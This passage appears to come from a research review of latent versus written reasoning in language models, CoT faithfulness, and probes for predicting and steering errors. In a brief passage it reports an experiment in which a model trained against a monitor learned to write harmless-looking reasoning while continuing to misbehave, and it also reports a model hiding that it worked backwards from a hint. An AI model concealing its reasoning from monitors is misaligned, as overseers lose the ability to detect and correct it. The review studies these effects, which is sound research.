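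Results on a wider set of tasks agree. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete half of the tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. It did especially well on tasks that require sequential steps. This is a recent change, since most capability gains between GPT-4 and the models before Astra had come from written reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

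Extra depth alone doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet on long strings of simple calculations, Astra could handle about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 and four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could guess some of the results without doing every step, but on new versions designed to prevent this, its lead over the other OpenAI models was still about threefold.

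Looping may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses a looped design, along with OpenAI's statement that it limited how much the model relies on looping. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, which is how it helped Zhang and colleagues' small model. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent in general. Outside researchers can't test either explanation by reading Astra's activations, as Biran and colleagues did with Llama 3, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights.

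## Does written reasoning remove these errors or add others?

Written reasoning removes many of the errors that models make when they chain steps internally, and it helps them retrieve facts that they have stored but can't recall directly. It also adds errors, because a long chain gives a model more chances to make a mistake and more text to draw shortcuts from. The text is also an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer, since a model can write steps that its answer didn't depend on.

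### Why writing a step down helps

Suppose a model must complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and first writes "The performer is John Lennon". The next forward pass starts at the first layer with Lennon's name already in the text. Writing the name should therefore help whether the model had too few layers for both steps or had stored the fact about his spouse where its upper layers couldn't reach it.

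*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves what transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve in principle, with and without written steps. Without written steps, they can solve only problems that suit parallel computation, in which few calculations depend on the results of others. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T (a network of about T simple logical operations) can solve.

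The benefit of written reasoning also depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds more on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand. These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find.

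The benefit of written reasoning has depended heavily on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between prompts that asked for written reasoning and prompts that asked for an immediate answer. Writing out the steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without it.

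Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. Written reasoning helped mainly with carrying out a plan, such as solving a set of equations, and less with making one. Models did better when they wrote the plan and left the calculation to conventional software.

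In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) found much the same pattern in three open models from 2024. Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on two mathematics tests and at most 4.6 points on two tests of general knowledge and science. Kurtulush also sorted the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by how many calculations each needs. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

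| Calculations needed | Correct, immediate answer | Correct, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but the trend fits the idea that the model's depth limits its immediate answers. It could also reflect the extra computation, since the model could write up to 2,048 tokens when reasoning and only 32 when answering immediately. Kurtulush acknowledges that the study can't separate these explanations. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the gain, because it was still 60 to 65 points on GSM-Symbolic, the version with changed names and numbers.

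Written reasoning lowered a model's score in one case. On a programming test, the smallest Qwen model's score fell from 74.4% to 45.7% when it reasoned before writing the code, while the larger model's score rose from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush does not explain the drop.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

When a model gets a factual question wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion separated these two failures in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026).

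To test whether a model has stored a fact, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers show it the Wikipedia text that comes before the word "Boardwalk" and ask it to continue. They also try the same text followed by a question. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either task are correct. The researchers switch off written reasoning, which they call thinking, so that the model can't work out the answer.

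To test recall, the researchers remove the surrounding text and ask four questions about each fact. For example, two ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model has to pass all four. They then repeat the questions with thinking switched on and classify each fact.

| | Passes without thinking | Passes only with thinking | Fails either way |
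|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
| Not stored | Under 0.5% of cases | Inference from other facts, or a fact the storage test missed | Storage failure |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find a fact it already has. That seems right, although a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

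A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that answered each question correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 75% of the time. So some "recall failures" must be facts the model can recall when asked in the right way. But the stricter rule for recall doesn't explain all the failures, because GPT-5 recalled only 83% of its stored facts on the direct questions alone, and 74% on the reversed ones.

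Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts almost as often as common ones, but it recalled them much less reliably. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 85% of those from the most visited. An error about an obscure subject may therefore look like missing knowledge when the model has stored the fact but can't recall it.

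Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. This may partly explain why Sprague and colleagues found so little benefit from reasoning on knowledge tests. Many of those tests were multiple choice, and a list of options removes much of the difficulty that reasoning helps with. They also used prompts to make models reason, while the best results in the newer study come from models trained to do so.

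Thinking can help a model answer even a question that has only one step, though it isn't obvious why. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler, close to the 27.9% the model reached with its own reasoning. The filler contains no result for the model to read back, so the extra processing must have helped by itself. Adding more filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched real reasoning when a question counted as solved if any of many attempts succeeded.

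The content of the reasoning helped as well. With reasoning off, the model named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off. It still answered correctly, but when it was given filler instead of the facts, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts seems to make the answer easier to retrieve.

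The model can also get these related facts wrong. When every fact in its reasoning was correct, it reached the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. But hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A plot that allows for this by comparing each question's success rates with and without false facts has a slope of 0.84, where 1 would be expected if false facts made no difference. Even this may overstate the effect, because some of the rates came from as few as ten attempts, and noise from such small samples flattens the slope even when there is no real effect.

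### Where long chains break

A model can get any written step wrong, and the mistake stays in the text, where later steps may build on it. As with latent chaining, the chance that the whole chain is right is the product of the chances for each step. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and a chain of fifty 61% of the time, so accuracy would fall with length even if the model were equally good at every step.

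Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave four small open models seven tasks that they could lengthen without changing the method, such as long multiplication, counting objects and tracking a state through 10 to 50 actions. In each task, one or two kinds of error accounted for most of the decline in accuracy as the chains grew, while the other kinds together changed little. With 50 actions to track, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name. In multiplication, one recurring error was splitting a number into the wrong digits.

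The model gave a wrong name because it picked the wrong one out of a long text, not because it failed to understand the method. Writing out the reasoning had turned a long inference into many short lookups, and the typical error became a failed lookup.

When Li and colleagues examined the models at these points, they found signals for both the right and the wrong word. Some attention heads strengthened the wrong signal and weakened the right one, and switching off a single head often restored the correct answer. The models also used many of the same components to produce right and wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, six of the ten heads that contributed most to the output were the same for both.

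The researchers then trained a small network to choose which head to switch off during a chain. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 6.8 points. When the researchers supplied the exact location of every error, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. The method could evidently correct many errors but was much worse at detecting them. The four models are small by current standards, so the lengths at which they fail don't show the limits of the strongest models.

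### Shortcuts within a written chain

A model can write out every step and still take its final answer from a surface cue. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* with six-layer models they trained to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

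One model had the whole written chain in its context. Another solved each part of the expression in a separate context containing only that part and any results passed back to it. The researchers made a value deep inside the chain match the final answer in every training example. The first model could therefore copy this value instead of calculating the answer, but the second couldn't because the value wasn't in its context.

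Both models got every answer right while the match held. When the researchers broke it, the model that saw the whole chain scored 7.0%, while the other scored 87.3%. The model that saw the whole chain gave the planted value in 92.7% of its answers. In five more versions with different cues, it never scored above 15% and followed the cue between 70% and 99% of the time.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple rules. The first model could represent the correct procedure, but copying was simpler and fitted the training data equally well. Access to more text gave the model more ways to reach the right answer without using the correct procedure.

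The same kind of model also failed without a planted cue on chains longer than those in training. It scored 14% on chains 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, while the model that worked on one part at a time scored 99.6%. That failure doesn't show which rule the first model had learned. These experiments also don't show how often deployed models take such shortcuts, because the models were tiny and the researchers had made the cues easy to find.

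### Knowing the facts and choosing the wrong action

Some recent AI agents skip written reasoning to save time and money. They use a model that scores a list of possible actions in a single pass and picks one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested seventeen such systems in settings including simulated households and customer service. They also asked factual questions about each situation, such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was carrying.

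For the five most accurate of these systems, 73–81% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The questions might have left out something the decision required, so the researchers built 1,200 artificial situations in which the facts determined the correct action. Each included a list of four rules and an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held.

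JEV, a commercial system, identified the relevant facts in these situations almost perfectly, and it chose the right action every time when given only the facts and the rules. But when it had to work from the full history, it chose correctly 79.1% of the time. Like the models that could recall both facts in a two-step question, it could do each part but often failed to combine them. Adding JEV's own factual answers to the prompt raised its score to 96.8%, so having the intermediate results written down helped here, even though JEV hadn't produced them as part of written reasoning.

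Unlike JEV, GPT-6.1 reasoned before answering, and it chose correctly from the full history 92.8% of the time. In 60 of its 86 errors, it misread at least one of the four relevant facts, whereas JEV had the facts right in almost all of its errors. This suggests that reasoning changes the most common kind of error as well as reducing the number of errors, though GPT-6.1 and JEV differ in more than whether they reason.

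In the main benchmark, fourteen of the fast systems chose wrongly in the same 141 situations despite having the facts right. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of these, compared with 88% overall, at about 70 times JEV's cost per decision. The 40% figure may be too low, because one would expect to find faulty answer keys among situations that every system gets wrong. In the three simulated environments, between 34% and 96% of the choices marked as errors when GPT-6.1 had the facts right turned out to be equally good moves.

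GPT-6.1 also had a weakness that the fast systems mostly lacked. In customer service, when the expected next step was an action that the customer had usually just confirmed, it wrote another reply instead 16.7% of the time, compared with 3–7% for four of the strongest fast systems. The answer key may penalize caution too heavily here, but a customer who has already said yes would probably find another reply annoying.

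### Can a reader tell the route from the text?

Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning records how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on written reasoning and found that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

Barez and colleagues call a chain *faithful* if it names the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Changing a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the stated reasons, and the text shouldn't leave out a major cause. They add that the steps should be logically sound, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

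Models break these conditions in several ways. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which a user gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's written derivation looked normal, but internally the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Barez and colleagues describe tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint it was given about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also note other researchers' warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem.

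A model may also correct a mistake without mentioning it. It might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 when it adds up the sides. On difficult competition problems, models have made nonsensical leaps and still arrived at the right answer, which suggests that they reached it some other way.

Barez and colleagues think part of the cause is the way transformers compute. Several routes can contribute to an answer at once, as the circuits traced in Haiku showed, but written reasoning can present only one at a time. In one experiment they describe, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. When a deletion does change the answer, the result can be hard to interpret, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would have written, and that alone may change the answer.

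Other researchers argue that on hard tasks the written steps are part of the computation, and Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen. Kurtulush's results support this view. Qwen2.5-32B solved one of the 14 longest problems when it answered immediately and 13 when it wrote out its reasoning, so the writing must have contributed something. When a model can already answer a question immediately, the steps may contribute nothing. A chain therefore deserves more trust when the model can't solve the problem without it. Models will need written steps for fewer tasks as they improve at latent chaining.

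A transcript alone can't show which route a model took, because a model that writes out steps may still have recalled the answer or copied it from a hint. Simple tests can help, such as asking for the answer without reasoning, changing a step to see whether the conclusion changes, or adding a misleading hint and checking whether the model mentions it. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may not have needed the steps, though it could still have used them when it wrote them. Confirming that a particular step caused the answer requires intervening on the model's activations, and current methods for this are slow and hard to apply to long texts.

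Developers can also accidentally make written reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning but kept misbehaving.

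## Can internal signals forecast an error and its kind?

Probes and traced circuits can help identify wrong answers, sometimes much better than a model's own confidence does. They are worse at identifying the kind of error. Most of them work best once the model has written its answer, so they are more useful for checking answers than for forecasting errors. Researchers have had little success using these signals to correct a model. Nearly all the evidence comes from small open models, because outside researchers can't read the activations of the strongest commercial ones.

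### Probes for wrong answers

A probe can learn to predict errors without information about which pathway produced the answer. Researchers mark a model's answers right or wrong and train the probe to tell the two apart. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this with four models and ten sets of questions. They found that the probe's accuracy depended a good deal on which token it read. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the activations at "Hartford" reveal more about whether the answer is right than those at the end of the sentence.

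The table shows AUROCs for two of the models. Confidence here is the model's lowest score for any token in the answer itself.

| Model and task | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the answer | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, resolving pronouns | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
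| Llama 3 8B, resolving pronouns | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Only the probe at the end of the question strictly forecasts errors, because the model hasn't started its answer at that point. Its scores of 0.72 to 0.82 are useful, though they may partly reflect how hard the questions are. The probe at the answer scores higher than confidence in all six rows, by 0.04 to 0.39. The gain is smallest where confidence already works well, as with Llama 3 on mathematics.

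These probes did not transfer well. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, it rarely predicted errors better than the model's confidence did. The exceptions mostly involved tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Even those results may overstate how well the probes transfer. When a probe's ranking was worse than chance, the researchers reversed it, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, but someone using the probe on a new task wouldn't know to do that.

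Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth instead of a single general one. That would fit the idea that recall and inference leave different internal signs when they fail. But the tasks also differ in wording and format, which alone can stop a probe from transferring between them.

### What a confidence probe reads

A probe that forecasts errors might be picking up either the model's separate estimate of its own knowledge or the process that finds the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in eight models with 2 to 13 billion weights. They had each model answer every question 32 times, then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict the share of correct answers.

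The researchers then blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View" in a question about who owns it, so that the model could no longer answer. They restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how much of the correct answer and of the probe's confidence came back. If the answer and the confidence depend on the same circuits, a place that restores half of one should restore half of the other. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation between places.

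A cruder test, which switched off whole attention or MLP layers, gave weaker support. A similar rule typically explained about a third of the variation, although the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Removing some layers damages a model's general language ability, which would affect both the answer and the probe even if they depended on different circuits.

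The results suggest that a confidence probe mostly reads the retrieval process. If so, it could detect a weak or conflicting memory but might miss an error that comes from a strong wrong association. The tracing experiment can't settle this, because Teplica and colleagues left out questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less. They suspect that in some cases where the probe was confident and wrong, it was detecting the path to the model's wrong answer. They tested almost only recall, so the results may not hold for latent chaining.

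### Checking a step through its circuit

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, look for errors in circuits instead. Their method, *circuit-based reasoning verification*, checks the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B one step at a time:

1. The researchers replace the MLP in each layer with a transcoder, much as in the tracing of Haiku's circuits.
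2. For each written step, they draw an attribution graph and keep the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.
3. They reduce the graph to a fixed list of numbers. Some of these describe the output, such as how probable the chosen token was. Others describe how many features are active in each layer and how strongly, or how densely the features connect to each other.
4. A classifier that combines many small decision trees learns from labelled steps to predict whether a new step is wrong.

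The researchers tested the method on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school math problems in GSM8K. For the expressions, they kept a step's label only if a larger language model and a computer program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and checked many of its labels by hand. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, since a later step can be a correct calculation from a wrong number.

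| AUROC for wrong steps | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit method | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best measure of confidence | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best method that follows activations across layers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Best simple probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The circuit method clearly beats confidence, and it draws on information that confidence doesn't capture. When the researchers left out the general description of the graph, which includes the probability of the output, the AUROC for arithmetic fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The method also beat confidence separately on expressions with five, seven and ten operations, so differences in difficulty can't explain its advantage. The numbers describing the graph's shape mattered least, even though Zhao and colleagues call the signal a "structural fingerprint". Leaving out those numbers lowered the AUROC to 0.91, while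 leaving out the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.88.

The comparison with simple probes is less convincing. The probes here scored little better than guessing, whereas those of Orgad and colleagues reached 0.92 and 0.95 on mathematics. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole step instead of reading them at the token that gave the result. They report that reading the last token of the step worked slightly worse, but they don't mention testing the token that gave the result. Errors were also very rare in some of the data, which makes a probe harder to train. A better-placed probe might have closed much of the gap.

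When errors are rare, even a detector with a respectable AUROC can also flag many correct steps for each error it catches. Only about 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so 100,000 steps would include about 200 errors. To catch 190 of them, or 95%, the circuit method would also flag about 79,000 correct steps. Catching the same share of errors meant flagging 37% of the correct steps on arithmetic and 80% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for routine use and present it as a way to study errors.

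Like the probes, the classifier transferred poorly. One trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but scored only 0.65 on Boolean expressions. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. But GSM8K uses ordinary sentences while the other tasks use symbols, and this difference may explain some of the poor transfer.

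Other researchers think the problem is reading only a single layer. Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues argue in *Truth as a Trajectory* that single-layer probes learn surface patterns in the words, and propose tracking how activations change from layer to layer. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual errors in individual steps of medical reasoning, and reports a signal that does not depend on how complex the reasoning is. The older methods that look across layers did poorly in the circuit study, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.69, so this approach may not be enough.

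Unlike a risk score, a circuit can suggest what went wrong. In one example, Llama was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly got 14 for the inner brackets, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding them. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

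This is good evidence about the cause of that error. Zhao and colleagues also corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. But two successes don't show how often the method would find the cause of an error or how many correct answers it would make wrong.

### Sorting errors by how often they recur

Orgad and colleagues made an early attempt to predict the kind of error as well as its presence. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single answer.

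| Pattern over 30 attempts | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

The probes reliably detected when a model was guessing but were poor at detecting when it would keep making the same mistake. This limits their usefulness, because repeating the question already exposes guesses, while a repeated mistake looks like knowledge. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of persistent error in medical questions with a familiar but misleading answer.

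These categories describe behaviour, so they don't show which pathway produced an error. A model might repeat a wrong answer because it stored a false fact, relied on a strong shortcut or made the same faulty inference every time. An operator would want to treat these causes differently, but the probe would group them together.

### Three kinds of medical error

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to sorting errors by cause. Llama 3.1 8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, writing out its reasoning, and produced 34,532 wrong answers. Liu sorted these wrong answers as follows.

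| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reasoning chain | 34.5% | The facts are mostly right but the logic connecting them fails |
| Overthinking | 31.0% | The model got the same question right in at least six of its ten attempts |
| Knowledge deficit | 21.5% | The model states incorrect medical facts |
| Unclear | 13.0% | None of these clearly applies |

"Overthinking" is a misleading name. The definition also requires the answer to be longer than 200 tokens, but more than 99% of the wrong answers were that long, so in practice an overthinking error is a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. Liu uses the term to label this behaviour and makes no claim about the process behind it.

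A classifier reading the activations at the end of each finished answer identified the three kinds with 51.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. For a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy was 46.9%. So the activations contain information about the kind of error, but the classifier mislabeled about half of the answers.

A predictor of error type can't be much more accurate than the labels it was trained on, and the labels for knowledge deficits and broken chains are unreliable. They were assigned by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Two senior medical students who checked a sample of 500 agreed with 82% of its knowledge deficit labels and 71% of its broken chain labels. When Liu had two stronger Claude models relabel 100 answers, both changed about 56% of Haiku's broken chain labels to knowledge deficit. A model that doesn't know a sign of a disease will often reason badly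 about a patient who has it, so whoever labels the answer has to guess which problem came first. People who review doctors' mistakes have the same difficulty.

The label for overthinking is more reliable because it comes from counting correct answers. Liu reports that a probe separated overthinking errors from the others with 71.6% accuracy. According to the abstract, this is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, but the main text gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

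The difference matters because the groups were unequal. Among 300 wrong answers with 100 overthinking errors, the probe would find about 34 of those errors and correctly label about 180 of the other 200 answers as not overthinking. It would therefore be right on about 214 of the 300, or 71%. A rule that always answered "not overthinking" would get 200 right, or 66.7%, without using the activations. Averaging the probe's accuracy on the two groups, 34% and 90%, gives the balanced figure of 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

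Before the model began its answer, the balanced accuracy was only 54.4%, which made the signal almost useless as a forecast. Liu compares this figure with 71.6%, but the proper comparison is with 62.3%, so balanced accuracy rises by about eight points as the model writes, not seventeen.

Liu infers that the probe detects something that develops while the model reasons. That may be right, but the label depends on how the model did across all ten attempts at a question, so every wrong answer to that question gets the same label. The probe may therefore be estimating from the finished text whether the model usually gets the question right, without detecting what went wrong in the particular answer.

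### A direction for the kind of error

Ramdan reports a much stronger result. In twelve models with 70 million to 30 billion weights, a single direction in the activations separates retrieval from computation. Within one school subject, such as physics or geography, it distinguishes recall questions from reasoning questions almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996 to 1.000). Among wrong answers to MMLU, it distinguishes reasoning errors from factual errors with an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.951. The direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction for correctness.

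If this holds up, the route would reveal the kind of error but not whether an error has occurred. Suppose a model answers 100 questions by recall and 100 by computation, and gets 30 of each wrong. Both groups have the same error rate, so knowing the route doesn't help find the 60 errors. But if recall produces only factual errors and computation only reasoning errors, the route sorts all 60 correctly once some other method has found them. An operator could then look up the missing fact for a factual error and ask the model to write out its steps for a reasoning error.

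The main doubt is that the abstract doesn't explain how Ramdan decided which wrong answers were reasoning errors. If every wrong answer to a calculation question counted as one, the direction could work just by detecting calculation questions, which Nabi found is easy to do from the wording alone. A stricter test would include calculation questions that the model got wrong because it lacked a fact, and check whether the direction groups those with the factual errors.

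Two directions can also be at right angles while the readings along them rise and fall together. For example, if half of a model's activations sit at (1, 1) and the other half at (−1, −1), the two axes are at right angles, but either reading predicts the other perfectly. The right angle alone therefore can't show that the route fails to predict errors. Showing that would require comparing error rates at different readings.

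Liu's results suggest the opposite. In Llama, the direction from knowledge deficits to overthinking errors was closely aligned with the direction from wrong answers to right ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.86. The studies may not conflict, because Ramdan uses internal signals from the prompt, while Liu uses signals from the finished answer. Overthinking is also defined by how often the model succeeds, so it should overlap with correctness.

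### Why reading an error doesn't correct it

If a direction in the activations distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones, it seems natural to push the model towards the correct side. Liu tried this with overthinking and the other two kinds of error. The simplest version works like the push towards reasoning or memory, except that the direction, v, runs from the average activation on one kind of error to the average on correct answers.

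Liu tested 29 settings for pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction, on up to 1,273 new questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The settings differed in the size of the push, the number of layers and whether the direction came from average differences, a probe's weights or activations at the end of the question. Pushing towards the correction for a particular kind of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and pushing along the part of the direction that all three kinds share lowered it by 12.1 points.

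The pushes were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in three settings that Liu examined more closely, but at least as many answers changed for the worse as for the better. The same code also raised the model's refusals from four in 50 requests to nine, so a programming fault probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

A more plausible one is that the direction also carries information the model needs for answering. Liu measures this with a *specificity ratio*, the share of v's squared length that lies outside the direction common to all three kinds of error:

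specificity = |v − (part of v along the common direction)|² / |v|²

For example, if v is (0.94, 0.34) and the first number is the component along the common direction, the specificity is 0.34², or about 0.12. The average specificity in Llama was 0.119, so most of each push went along a direction that separates right from wrong answers in general. A uniform push along that direction did serious damage.

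Removing the overthinking direction entirely also lowered accuracy, by 3.6 points. This corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 right answers wrong. In a smaller test, removing ten random directions made little difference on average. Liu accepts that the warning signal may share its direction with useful computation, or that the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. In either case, changing it would disrupt answers that were right.

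Liu contrasts the low ratio with one of 0.999 for the refusal direction, and suggests that a high ratio might predict whether steering will work. That comparison is weak because the ratio measures distance from the direction that the three medical errors share. Any unrelated direction scores close to 1, including a random one, and nobody would expect steering along a random direction to correct anything.

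Timing could also be part of the problem. The probe works best on a finished answer, after the mistake has happened, so it may be detecting a consequence of the error, and changing that needn't affect the cause. Liu tried intervening only when a probe signalled an error while the model was writing, but the probe had been trained on finished answers and flagged 93% of the tokens, and accuracy did not improve.

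The negative result is limited because each test had only about a 20% chance of establishing that an effect was negligibly small. The 29 settings also used largely the same questions and similar directions, so they aren't independent tests, which weakens Liu's argument that 29 results near zero are decisive together. A small network trained to adjust each activation differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. Hong and colleagues improved several models by steering them towards reasoning or memory, so the failure doesn't extend to every direction or task.

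### Missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar problem in medical triage. They gave language models 400 messages and case descriptions, of which 144 described a hazard that needed urgent action. Qwen2.5 7B detected 65 of these, or 45%. Yet a probe on its activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

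Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. That overstates the gap, partly because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, which measures something else. The detection rate also came from searching the model's replies for fixed phrases, such as "call your doctor". It rose from 45% to 73% when the researchers used a search that recognised other ways of recommending urgent action.

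The probe may also have used differences between the sources of the cases. One doctor wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other 200 were real patient messages and nearly all harmless. A classifier that could only identify a case's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The activations may still contain a good deal of information about hazards, but the probe's AUROC of 0.982 probably overstates how much.

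More importantly, that probe detects hazards, not the model's errors. To study errors, Basu and colleagues compared the hazards Qwen caught with those it missed, and found a direction that separated them with an AUROC of 0.814. But they appear to have calculated the direction from the same 144 cases they tested it on, and with 3,584 numbers per case, some of that separation could be chance.

They then tried four ways of correcting the misses. Two pushed Qwen's activations, at different layers, from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones. A third strengthened features associated with hazards. The fourth used Steerling-8B, a model that processes text through 33,732 named medical concepts, which researchers can turn up or down.

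| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strong push | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, moderate push | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
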